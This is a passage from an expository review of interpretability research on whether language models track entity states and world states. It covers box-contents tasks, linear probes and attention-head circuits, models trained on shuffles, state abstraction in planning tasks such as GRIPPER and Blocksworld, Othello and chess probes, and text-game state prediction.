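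*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the idea on open models by comparing each with a version its developers had trained further on code. For boxes that at least one operation had changed, the code versions of DeepSeek and of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models did clearly better. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help.

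The best model, Code Llama 70B with additional instruction training, scored 64.9% on boxes affected by at least one operation. The original Llama 7B scored 4.3% on those boxes and 97.9% on boxes that no operation had touched, so its overall score of 28.7% is almost useless as a measure of tracking.

These comparisons are better than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they are also confounded, because the code versions had received more training in total, about 500 billion additional tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. No model in the study had received the same amount of additional ordinary text, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from code.

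### Reading the boxes from the last word

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines models' activations to find out how the models arrive at their answers. (Zilu Tang is not the Tang of the KinGPT study.) The team worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, but used Llama-3.1-70B for texts with several operations and Gemma-2-2B to check some results on single operations.

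The descriptions were reworded from "Box 1 contains the peach" to "the peach is in Box 1". With the original wording, a model could complete "Box 1 contains the" by copying whatever followed those words earlier. The new order also puts the box number after the object, so the activations at the number can include information about both.

If a model tracks the state incrementally, the location of every object should be decodable at the end of the text, whichever box the question names. Only the contents of the named box should be decodable if the model instead retrieves them at query time.

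To compare the two hypotheses, the researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the residual stream at the last "the" in "Box 1 contains the", with separate probes for each layer and each of the 100 possible objects. The table shows the correct outputs for three of the objects in the example.

| Probe | What it predicts about an object | Apple | Clock | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box it is in, if any | Box 1 | Box 2 | none |
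| Local | Whether it is in the box in question | yes | no | no |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions it | yes | yes | yes |

Only nine of the 100 objects appear in this text, so a probe could score 91% on mentions by always answering no. The researchers therefore report accuracy only on the objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing among the eight answers. The local probes reached almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the last token contains information about the whole scene, but it isn't organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

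The local score is less impressive than it looks. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, about six in seven are outside the box in question, so a probe that always answered no would be right about 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. In the last layer, CodeLlama's local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it (precision). When the researchers probed the box number in the question, two words earlier, recall was 36% and precision 9%. Most of the information about the box therefore seems to arrive at the very end.

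The last layers at "the" also prepare the next word, which is the answer, so a local probe there may partly detect which object the model is about to name. That fits query-time retrieval, but "the" is a poor place to look for the contents of the other six boxes, because even a model that had tracked all seven would no longer need those six to answer.

### One operation per layer?

A model that ignores the other boxes could still work through the changes to the relevant box one at a time. It would have to do this across its layers, because all the operations on that box come before the question. As with the flips in Othello, each update would need a later layer than the one before. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this limit for models of this design. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers, which is enough in principle for 12 updates.

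In the example, Box 1 contains the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the apple as well. If the model added one object at a time, a probe for the earliest contents would work best in an early layer, and probes for later contents would work best in later layers. If the model processed all the operations at once, no layer would represent the earlier contents separately. Probes could still partly recover them, but only because they overlap with the final contents, and they would do so in the same layers as probes for the final contents.

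Tang, Zhao and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state of the box, using only texts that the model had completed correctly. The results fit parallel processing in both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The layers where probes worked best for earlier states did not consistently come before those for later states, whether the text contained few or many operations on the box.

### How the model finds an added object

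The researchers next traced which attention heads CodeLlama uses to answer correctly after a "put" operation. They ran the model on a text and on a copy with different objects, then replaced the heads' outputs on the original text, one head at a time, with their outputs on the copy. If the correct object became less probable, that head had contributed to the answer. They then looked for earlier heads that supplied information to these, and found four groups of heads in all.

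For "Put the watch into Box 1", followed by "Box 1 contains the", the groups work in this order:

1. Group D acts in early layers at the "1" in the "put" phrase, where it records the position of the watch in the text.
2. Group C acts in middle layers at the "1" in the question. It attends to the earlier "1" and fetches that position.
3. Group B acts in middle layers at the final "the" and fetches the position from the "1" in the question.
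4. Group A acts in later layers at the same "the". It attends to "watch" and makes that word more probable.

The model retrieves the peach, which was in the box from the start, by a similar route. The two routes share many heads in groups A and B but few in C and D. Still, the group D heads could be swapped between the routes, so different heads seem to perform the same function. Both routes also carry the position in the same directions of the residual stream. This position information resembles the order tags that link people to their countries in static texts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) similarly found that a model's activations for a question depend on when the text mentioned the relevant fact, not on which person the question is about.

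On this account, "put" creates a second link to Box 1's number instead of changing a stored entry for the box. The model has to find both links to answer the question, but it often finds only one. In texts with one such operation, CodeLlama's most probable next word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its full answer was right only 19% of the time. It usually listed either the original objects or the new ones, and rarely both. Gemma-2-2B's full answers were right 1% of the time. The four groups therefore better explain how the model finds one correct object than how it assembles the full contents of a box.

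### How the model suppresses a removed object

The sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2" should make the model less likely to answer that the jar is in Box 2. Replacing attention heads is poorly suited to finding what keeps a word out of an answer, so the researchers measured each object's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability, with and without the "remove" sentence.

In CodeLlama, adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but the removed object's logit rose less, so that object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present when the question was about a different box. The model therefore seems to suppress the object for every box. In the original task that gives the right answer, because each object is in only one place. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, which the researchers list as models without code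 training, so it probably isn't a side effect of code training.

To find where this information is stored, they trained 700 probes, one for each object-box pair. Each probe predicted whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had been removed. Within a "remove" phrase, the probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number, most clearly in early layers. The researchers call this signal a remove tag.

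They then erased the directions that the probes had found, one layer at a time. When they did this at "jar" in the "remove" phrase, the model often listed the jar again. Erasing the tag at the box number had no such effect, and neither did pushing the activations there towards "present". The activations at the box number thus contain the more useful record, that the jar has left Box 2 in particular, but CodeLlama doesn't seem to use it. Probing alone would have wrongly suggested that it does. For "put" operations, however, erasing the corresponding tag at the box number did change the answer.

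The researchers treat "move" as a removal combined with an addition. But if the apple's tag suppressed it completely, the model could never list the apple in Box 1 after the move, so the link to the new box must sometimes outweigh the tag. The researchers also leave open how the tag reaches the final word. They tested whether it travels as a position, as the link to an added object does, but the answer changed as predicted in only about 15% of cases.

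### Three failures that the tag predicts

If a model applies a removal to every box, it should fail on texts where the same object is in two boxes. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. The next sentence is "Remove the pill from Box 0", and the question is what Box 3 contains. The correct answer is the jar and the pill, because nothing was removed from Box 3. A model that tags "pill" as removed regardless of the box will list only the jar.

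The researchers wrote 300 texts of this kind and 300 for each of two other cases. In one, the instruction is to remove a hat from Box 0, although the hat is in Box 3, and the question is about Box 3. In the other, someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected that error.

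| Case | CodeLlama-13B: left out | CodeLlama-13B: restored | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Llama-3.1-70B: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't contain the object | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| The same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the best evidence because it has only one sensible answer. The misplaced hat produces more errors, but an instruction to remove a hat from a box without one is odd, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the text had confused the two boxes. Models can also leave out an object for other reasons, and the paper gives no error rate for the same texts without the "remove" sentence. The repairs partly make up for this missing comparison, because erasing the tag restored the pill in about three quarters of the failures.

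The account doesn't fully explain the results for the returning peach. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed, although a permanent tag on "peach" should have caused errors there too. Its 50% repair rate means little because it failed on only 1% of 300 texts, or about three. CodeLlama failed often, but erasing the tag seldom helped. The researchers suggest that the model also has to work out which operation came last, and erasing a tag can't supply that information. The larger model is evidently better at working out the last operation.

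### Models trained on shuffles

Belinda Li and Andreas, who had studied the beakers, later worked with Guo on *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). The paper found that language models can learn to combine a series of changes across their layers. The researchers trained models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five items, and the models had to give the current order after each shuffle. Most experiments started with Pythia-160M, a small general model, but others used GPT-2 or networks without pretraining.

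Here are four shuffles of three items:

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C |
| 1. Swap the first two | B A C |
| 2. Swap the last two | B C A |
| 3. Swap the first two | C B A |
| 4. Swap the last two | C A B |

Working from top to bottom takes four steps, each of which depends on the one before. The associative algorithm saves time by combining the shuffles before applying them. Shuffles 1 and 2 together move the front item to the back, and so do shuffles 3 and 4. A network can compute both combinations in the same layer, because neither depends on the current order of the items. The next layer combines the two results into one rule, "move the front two items to the back", which turns A B C into C A B.

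Each layer doubles the number of shuffles the network has combined. In the idealised version, after layer *l* the vector at shuffle *t* contains the joint effect of the last 2^*l* shuffles. Four shuffles take two layers and 100 take seven, since 2^7 is 128. This fits a theoretical result by Fagnou and colleagues, reported in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, that tracking entities through *n* changes can require log *n* + 1 layers.

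The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the shuffles add up to an odd or even number of swaps. After an even number, three items can only be in the order A B C, B C A or C A B, and after an odd number they must be in one of the other three orders. The example has four swaps, so C B A is impossible. The network can determine the parity in a few layers, however long the sequence is, because the total doesn't depend on the order of the swaps. It then chooses among the remaining three orders by combining shuffles, much as in the associative algorithm.

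To see which method a model had learned, Li and colleagues ran it on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. At a chosen layer, they copied the activations from the first run into the second for every token up to a certain point, and checked whether the model gave its first answer again. The number of tokens they had to copy grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer combines twice as many shuffles as the last. In a model that worked step by step, the information would move forward by one shuffle per layer.

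Linear probes gave matching results. The share of final orders they could decode grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In some models, probes could also decode early on whether the number of swaps was odd or even. At that stage they gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if the network had narrowed six orders down to three. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step updating, but they caution that a more complicated method could produce the same patterns.

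Models that used the associative algorithm generally performed better on long sequences. Pythia tended to learn this algorithm when it had been pretrained on text, and the parity version when it started from random weights. Pretraining made no such difference for GPT-2, which learned each method about half the time either way. Networks first trained on artificial documents, which contained only symbols for shuffles in uneven proportions, always learned the associative algorithm, so the benefit of pretraining in Pythia may not come from anything specific to language.

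These models produce an up-to-date state after every change, which CodeLlama apparently doesn't do with boxes. But they don't produce it by revising the previous state. In the example, a network can compute C A B at the last token without ever computing C B A there.

### Why the two results differ

Tang, Zhao and colleagues suspect the main reason is the wording of the box task, in which every operation names the objects it affects. In the original task, an object's last mention always gives its final location. For example, the last operation on the apple moves it to Box 1, and nothing that happens to other objects can change that. A model could therefore solve the whole task by finding each object's last mention, without tracking anything. "Swap the first two" names neither item, so a model has to combine the shuffles to know which items it affects.

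The two studies also differ in training. Li and colleagues trained their models on 900,000 sequences and scored them on the state after every shuffle. The models in the box study had no training on the task, and predicting ordinary text would rarely require them to know the contents of all seven boxes at every moment. Comparing the studies can't show which of the two differences matters more. Li and colleagues say that models may not use the same mechanisms for situations described in natural language.

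*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it adds a swap to the box task. It starts from the hypothesis that the model updates its representation of all the boxes when it reaches the swap. Interventions on the activations showed that the model still retrieves the object directly from its original mention, while information about the boxes passes through several intermediate tokens. So even with a swap, the model doesn't appear to store a new arrangement of the boxes, though it does some of the computation before the final word.

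### Could an updated state have escaped the probes?

The global probes were linear and read one token at a time. Othello-GPT shows that such a probe can easily miss a board state that the model represents, and the box study includes no non-linear probe for the contents of all the boxes. The local and mention probes succeeded, but this shows only that the method can find some kinds of information at the last word.

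The researchers tested the other words of the question and the period before it, and report that "the" gave the best results. They also probed the box number in each operation for that box's contents at that point. Recall was 29% and precision 13% for CodeLlama, and 51% and 15% for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures are low but well above random guessing among 100 objects, probably in part because the phrase describing the operation names one of them. This test used only the last layer, where the local probes had done well at "the". At a box number, the last layer is mostly predicting the punctuation mark that comes next, so a middle layer might have given better results.

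A state could also be spread over many tokens, with each holding a different part. The researchers' own account partly fits this description, since every phrase contains a link between an object and a box. But if the state were updated step by step, later phrases would also carry forward the results of earlier ones. Because these models read from left to right, the updated record would have to appear in the vectors of later words. The researchers therefore trained the three-way probes to report, at each box number, the status of every object and box mentioned so far. Accuracy was close to the one third expected from guessing. This is their best evidence against a running record, although a probe that read several tokens together would be a stronger test.

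The prompt may matter more than any of this. For the probes, the models received only the text, without instructions or solved examples, and they did badly. The table shows how often they gave the full contents of a box correctly.

| Model and prompt | After one operation on the box | After seven |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, bare text | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, bare text | 28.8% | 26.4% |
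| Llama-3.1-70B, two solved examples | 91.3% | 57.3% |

CodeLlama made many of its errors on empty boxes, which it rarely recognised, but even without those boxes it got only 12.6% right after one operation. Because it usually fails at the task, it may not show how models succeed at it. The layer-by-layer test avoids this problem by using only correct answers, but the paper describes no such restriction for the global and local probes. The researchers also saw signs that solved examples change how CodeLlama handles removals, and demonstrations had made other models rely more on the layout of an invented map. Running the global probes on Llama-3.1-70B with two solved examples would show whether it still gathers the facts only at the end when it answers most questions correctly.

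## Planning tasks: what a model keeps about the world when it has a goal

A model that has to rearrange objects doesn't need to track where all of them are. If its next step is to pick up a letter from the box in front of it, the other boxes don't matter yet. A probe for the complete state would then fail even if the model has kept everything its task requires.

In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) ask which reduced version of the world state a model keeps while it plans. (Zichao Li, the first author, is neither the Li of the Othello-GPT study nor Belinda Li.) They borrow the idea of state abstraction from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act. As Walsh, Li and Littman explain in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, such a program usually finds a solution faster if it ignores irrelevant information and treats groups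 of states as the same.

### Three levels of abstraction

A task in reinforcement learning has states *s*, actions *a*, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward R(s, a). An abstraction φ replaces each state with a simpler description φ(s), which several states can share. The three types of abstraction differ in what two states with the same description must have in common.

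- The world-irrelevant abstraction keeps the dynamics and the rewards. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for every action, and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), where each sum covers all next states s′ that share a given description. The current description and the action are therefore enough to predict the next description.
- The Q\*-irrelevant abstraction keeps the value of each action. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action.
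- The π\*-irrelevant abstraction keeps only the best action. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂), where π\* is the optimal policy.

The names are easy to misread because "irrelevant" refers to the information an abstraction discards. The world-irrelevant abstraction discards only what is irrelevant to the world's dynamics, so it keeps the most information. The other two are goal-oriented.

The three levels match three families of learning algorithms in Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Model-based algorithms estimate the transitions and rewards, model-free ones estimate the value of each action, and policy-based ones estimate only the policy.

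### Five containers in a row

Li and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that has just moved from Basket B to Basket A:

| Position | Container | Contents now | Target contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bucket A | car, key | car |
| 2 (agent) | Basket A | creature, letter | creature |
| 3 | Basket B | beer | nothing |
| 4 | Crate A | coat | beer, coat |
| 5 | Basket C | crown | crown |

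The agent can move one step left or right, grab an object from the container beside it, or put down an object it holds. It can hold several objects at once. The key and the letter are missing from the target, so the agent should be holding them at the end. The shortest plan takes eight actions: grab the letter, move left, grab the key, move right twice, grab the beer, move right and put the beer down.

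The world-irrelevant abstraction drops only the containers' names, because no action changes them or depends on them. It keeps the agent's position, the current and target contents of all five containers, and what the agent holds now and should hold at the end. These facts are enough to predict that a step to the left would bring the car and the key within reach.

The Q\*-irrelevant abstraction keeps five facts. The agent is at position 2, it holds nothing, the creature and the letter are within reach, the next object is the letter, and the containers still to visit are 0, −1, +1 and +2 steps from the agent. If Basket C held a lamp instead of the crown, both now and in the target, each action would have the same value as before, so the abstraction would give both states the same description.

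In the paper's reward function, an action earns r if it completes the target, −r if it doesn't, and −(r + r′) if it is illegal. Grabbing the letter has a value of −6r because the first seven actions in the plan earn −r each and the eighth earns r. Moving right first makes the plan one action longer (−7r), and grabbing the creature, which the agent would have to put back, makes it two actions longer (−8r). Trying to grab the distant crown is illegal and has a value of −7r − r′.

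The π\*-irrelevant abstraction records only that the next object is the letter and that it is within reach. If the beer were already in Crate A, the plan would take three actions instead of eight, but the best action would still be to grab the letter. The π\*-irrelevant abstraction therefore gives both states the same description, while the Q\*-irrelevant one distinguishes them.

In this example, the agent could instead move left first, fetch the key and pick up the letter on the way back, which also takes eight actions. The paper's labels accept only the letter as the next object, so a probe could score lower on a model that has an equally good plan.

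### GRIPPER and COOK

The REPLACE task gives a model the rules, the initial and target situations and, sometimes, the actions taken so far. The model has to write the remaining actions. Li and colleagues generated two datasets, each with 50,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test problems.

In GRIPPER, the containers are in a line, as in the example. According to the paper, GRIPPER problems need two to six actions, but the example has eight. COOK, which the researchers built with TextWorld, has ingredients in a two-by-three grid of rooms, and the agent moves north, south, east or west. TextWorld normally reports what has changed after each command, but here the model has to infer the changes itself.

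Each dataset mixes four versions of the text in equal parts. The basic version states everything. The second uses rarer nouns, adds colours and sizes, and varies the wording. The third doesn't say what the agent should hold at the end, so the model has to infer it from the objects missing from the target. The fourth also includes earlier actions, so the model has to work out the current situation.

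The researchers gave pretrained models two solved examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned copies of the models on 10,000 of the training problems, using only part of the training set to avoid changing the models' representations too much. The table shows how often the models' plans reached the target.

| Model | GRIPPER, prompted | GRIPPER, fine-tuned | COOK, prompted | COOK, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
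| Llama 2 7B | 3.8% | 87.2% | 2.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1% | 88.3% | 1.7% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 92.2% | 2.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% | 89.1% | 2.3% | 86.6% |

Among the prompted models, Phi-3 Medium did best on GRIPPER at 18.8%, but it was not significantly better than chance on COOK. Li and colleagues also probed a smaller Phi-3 model and Pythia-70M, as well as a network with Pythia-70M's design that they trained only on their task.

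### What the probes recovered

The probes read the activation at the last token before the model writes its next action, usually from the sixth layer from the end. They are non-linear, with one hidden layer. For each fact, the recovery rate is (x − β)/(1 − β), where x is the probe's score and β is the score of random guesses drawn from the label frequencies. It is therefore 0% for a probe no better than guessing and 100% for a perfect one. These are the rates on GRIPPER:

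| Fact | Level | Llama 3, prompted | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Phi-3 Medium, prompted | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | Full state only | 24% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| Current contents of each container | World | 8% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Target contents of each container | World | 11% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Objects to hold at the end | World | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Agent's position | World and Q\* | 20% | 99% | 76% | 93% |
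| Objects held now | World and Q\* | 30% | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Objects within reach | Q\* | 44% | 94% | 43% | 74% |
| Containers still to visit | Q\* | 3% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Next object | Q\* and π\* | 36% | 84% | 37% | 3% |
| Direction of next object | π\* | 18% | 92% | 60% | 54% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the recovery of most goal-oriented facts but had no effect on the recovery of the containers' contents. The pattern was the same in COOK, where the fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 99.6% on the agent's position and 9.2% on the current contents. Li and colleagues conclude that models that do the task well keep a goal-oriented abstraction and lose most of the general state, while models that perform close to chance don't keep any type of abstraction well.

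The pattern has exceptions. The agent can only put down objects it already holds, yet the probe recovered those objects at a rate near 30% in every model, including Pythia-70M. Phi-3 Medium scored 40% on the container names, although no action depends on them. The prompted Mistral solved only 2% of GRIPPER problems, but the probe recovered the agent's position at a rate of 59%.

The high scores for the next object and its direction are also less informative than they look, because the model is about to write the action at the last token and the probes may be detecting that output. The scores for the list of containers still to visit are better evidence that the fine-tuned models represent more than the next step, since the list covers more of the plan. In GRIPPER, the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models scored between 46% and 59% on this list, compared with at most 10% for the same models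 when prompted.

Li and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing what mattered for the goal. In ordinary GRIPPER, an object's colour is irrelevant, and the probe recovered nothing about it from Llama 2 13B. They then added an action for painting objects and required the new colour to differ from the old one. With this change, the probe's recovery of which colours a nearby object does not have rose from 0% to 37.7%, but its recovery of objects' actual colours reached only 1.9%. The model evidently represented part of the information needed to choose a legal colour but did not keep a general record of colours.

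In another variant, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on plans that included random legal moves. Training Othello-GPT on random games had produced a much more accurate board than training it on championship games. With Llama 3, however, the average for the facts in the world-irrelevant abstraction fell slightly, from 30.6% to 27.4%. Most of the original 30.6% comes from the agent's position, and the other four facts average about 14%.

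### Are the contents lost, or stored at another token?

The low scores for container contents apply only to the last token. Li and colleagues also probed the activations at the objects' names, averaged over every mention of each object. In the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, these activations alone gave a recovery rate of 95.7% for the current contents, and adding the last token's activation lowered it to 93.3%. The network therefore still holds the contents, and its attention heads can read them from those earlier tokens. The paper's claim that models discard the general state is too strong, because the results fit equally well with a model that retrieves the contents when a query requires them.

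But the 95.7% isn't good evidence of tracking either. The prompt states where every object starts, and most objects never move. In the five-container example, four of the seven objects stay put. The paper gives no score for a baseline that ignores the actions.

The comparison between container contents and objects within reach has another problem, because the two probes received different inputs. Both received the last token's activation, but the probe for whether an object was in a given container also received a plain word embedding of the object's name, while the probe for whether an object was within reach received the activations at the object's mentions. For each fact, the researchers chose the version of the probe in which the last token contributed most.

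The probe for objects within reach could have solved the problem itself. The activations at the object's name show which container it is in, and the last token shows where the agent is, so the probe only has to compare the two. For Llama 2 13B, it scored 42% without the last token and 92% with it, as one would expect if it made this comparison. A probe without the hidden layer still scored 81%, but its input included products of the two vectors' entries, which help with comparing them. The stronger evidence for a goal-oriented abstraction comes from the agent's position and the containers still to visit, which the probes read from the last token alone.

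### Would the same objection apply to Othello-GPT?

Li and colleagues use this framework to question what the board in Othello-GPT shows. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Othello-GPT's training task is to predict legal moves, so it needs at least a representation that separates positions with different legal moves.
2. In Othello, one can recover most of the board from the full set of legal moves.
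3. The reduced state that is sufficient for the task is therefore almost the same as the full board.
4. A probe would find the board whether the network had learned a general model of the world or only what its task requires.

The objection also applies to the intervention experiments. Changing a disc should change the predicted moves under either explanation, so the edits show that the network uses the board, but they don't show which kind of representation it has.

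But the second premise is doubtful. With ten empty squares left, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of legal moves. The 54 discs have 2⁵⁴ possible colourings, about 18 quadrillion. Many of those can't occur in a game, but the legal moves at that point still can't determine most of the board.

The discs affect which moves are legal later in the game, and a defender of the argument could say that this makes the board relevant to the task. But a representation that keeps whatever affects all future moves lets one predict how the game will develop, so it is a world-irrelevant abstraction. This defence therefore works only if a model of the world counts as part of the task.

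The probe results also suggest that Othello-GPT represents more than the current legal moves require. Many discs have no effect on which moves are legal, but the best linear probes still classified nearly every square correctly, although they did worse late in the game. Scoring the probes separately on discs that affect a legal move and discs that don't would help test this.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) supports the argument's conclusion but contradicts its second premise. It confirms that different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on Othello games to write out the board, the board it wrote was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the true one. The network used Mamba rather than Othello-GPT's transformer design.

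Vafa and colleagues also assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, fine-tuned networks on a small sample of these labels, and examined how the networks labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that end in the same position. Their transformer scored 0.703 on this measure, compared with 0.708 for one with no training on Othello. All five network designs they tested gave more similar labels to different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next moves. These findings don't contradict the probe results, because a network might represent the board and still not rely on it when it learns a new task.

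### The argument in chess

In chess, a list of legal moves gives even less information about the position. At the start of a game, White has 16 pawn moves and four knight moves. The list would be the same if Black had no queen, or if White's queen and a bishop had traded places. The score that Harang and colleagues use partly avoids this problem because it is based on sequences of four moves, which can differ between positions that have the same legal moves.

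If a chess network only had to predict legal moves, a probe that found all the opponent's pieces would be fairly good evidence of a general board representation. But Chess-GPT learned to predict human moves. People respond to threats, so a black queen affects White's probable moves even when it doesn't affect the legal ones. Chess-GPT may therefore track the queen only because this helps it predict moves. Networks trained on random legal games, such as those of Walker and Lyons, would be better for this test. Researchers could probe them for opposing pieces that don't affect any of the current player's legal moves.

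Li and colleagues also suggest that their framework reconciles the earlier studies, because probes succeed on facts that matter for a model's task, such as the colours of Othello discs, and fail on facts that don't, such as the locations of objects in boxes. This doesn't explain the results of Kim and Schuster, who asked models directly what was in a box. Many models answered wrongly even though the task required them to track the contents. The explanation better fits the later probes on box stories, which recovered the contents of the box in question much more accurately than the whole scene.

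### Stacking blocks

There seems to be no direct replication of this study on newer models. In the closest follow-up, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on two planning tasks. In Blocksworld, a robot arm builds a required stack by moving one block at a time. In Logistics, an airplane carries packages between cities. Without written intermediate states, the fine-tuned models reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of familiar size.

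The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of an action and trained linear probes on them. From the middle layers onward, the probes distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly. In Blocksworld, they also detected with perfect accuracy whether the arm was empty, but they were much less accurate about which block lay on which. In Logistics, the location of each package was hardest to recover.

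This is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that a successful planner may not have a fully decodable state, but it doesn't show that the missing facts are the ones irrelevant to the goal, since which block lies on which often determines the next action. Emami and colleagues note that facts about two varying objects were harder to decode than simpler ones, possibly because of the balance of true and false examples. The arm was empty about half the time, while a given block is rarely on top of another given block. Scoring block pairs that matter to the next action separately from pairs that don't would test whether the missing facts are the ones irrelevant to the goal.

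Emami and colleagues also checked whether a model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. Models trained on random plans did so in about 81% of test cases, compared with about 9% for models trained on the shortest plans. Yet the probes classified legal actions almost perfectly in both kinds of model. A model trained only on good plans can therefore represent that an action is legal and still give it a very low probability.

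Neither study intervened on the activations. A useful test would be to edit the agent's encoded position in a fine-tuned GRIPPER model and check whether the model grabs objects from the new container. Editing an object's encoded location at the tokens that mention it, while leaving the last token unchanged, would show whether the model retrieves the contents from those tokens.

### State in a reasoning model's notes

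Reasoning models can also write the state down. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested a Gemini reasoning model on Blocksworld and an equivalent problem about graphs. The paper suggests that the model uses its written reasoning as a memory for the state. In one example, it identifies a block it needs and lists the blocks it must clear to reach it. Such notes would be a goal-oriented abstraction in text, because they leave out stacks that don't affect the goal. But the evidence comes from summaries of the reasoning, which may omit what the model wrote down or kept only in its activations.

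*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines activations, using a version of Blocksworld that disguises the familiar actions. The model's representations of these actions changed as it reasoned, becoming more abstract and specific to the problem. The study concerns what the actions mean rather than where the blocks are, but it shows that the timing of a probe can matter, because a probe on the last token of the prompt would miss anything that a reasoning model works out later.

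Tests of output alone can't show what a model keeps about the world while it plans. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected and the model reasoned step by step. It could have done so by keeping a map of the whole maze or by following one path at a time.

An external record of the state makes it easier to test which facts an agent needs. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn an agent's observations into a short list of facts, which the agent uses to choose its actions. When the task was to find and place household objects, the list included the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target location and what it was carrying. For a classification task in a simulated science environment, the program kept a broader record of objects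 and their locations. Hiding the facts significantly reduced success for seven of the eight groups tested, by up to 36.1 percentage points. This is direct evidence that the agents used those facts, but it doesn't show what the language model would have kept in its activations without the list.

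## Predicting the next state of a text adventure

After every command, the program that runs a text adventure has to work out what happened to each object and store the result, whereas a planner can ignore most of its world. Researchers have tested whether general models can do the program's job by giving them the current state and a command and asking for the next state.

### Turning on a sink

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) used 31 short, human-written games that simulate scientific or everyday processes, such as mixing paint. They modified the games to output their full state, including each object's properties and its relations to other objects, in a structured text format called JSON. The average state contains about ten objects. The resulting dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, has 76,369 transitions, each with a state,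 a command and the state that follows.

In one example, a cup is in a sink and the command is "turn on sink". The command directly changes only the sink, and the game's rules then fill the cup with water. The stove in the same room doesn't change, but the model still has to include it in its answer.

GPT-4 received the true current state every time, usually with a description of the rules, so it never had to remember earlier commands. In one version it wrote out the full next state, and in another only the differences. Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,954 transitions, including cases where the correct next state is identical to the current one. These are its scores with rules written by a human expert:

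| What GPT-4 had to predict | Changed: full state | Changed: differences | Unchanged: full state | Unchanged: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transition | 59.9% | 51.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Only the command's direct effect | 77.1% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Only what the environment then does | 38.6% | 22.2% | 73.8% | 92.3% |

The 59.9% was GPT-4's best result on whole transitions that changed something. The model handled most on/off properties well and made most of its errors on properties such as temperature or a camera's focus, which require arithmetic or some knowledge of the world. When it had to predict both parts of a transition at once, it often left out changes in the environment that it got right when asked about them separately. In the example, it would predict that the sink turns on but the cup stays empty.

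Four of the researchers also did the task, on five games where GPT-4 had done especially badly. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. They had also chosen the transitions so that GPT-4 would fail on about half of them, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection of games.

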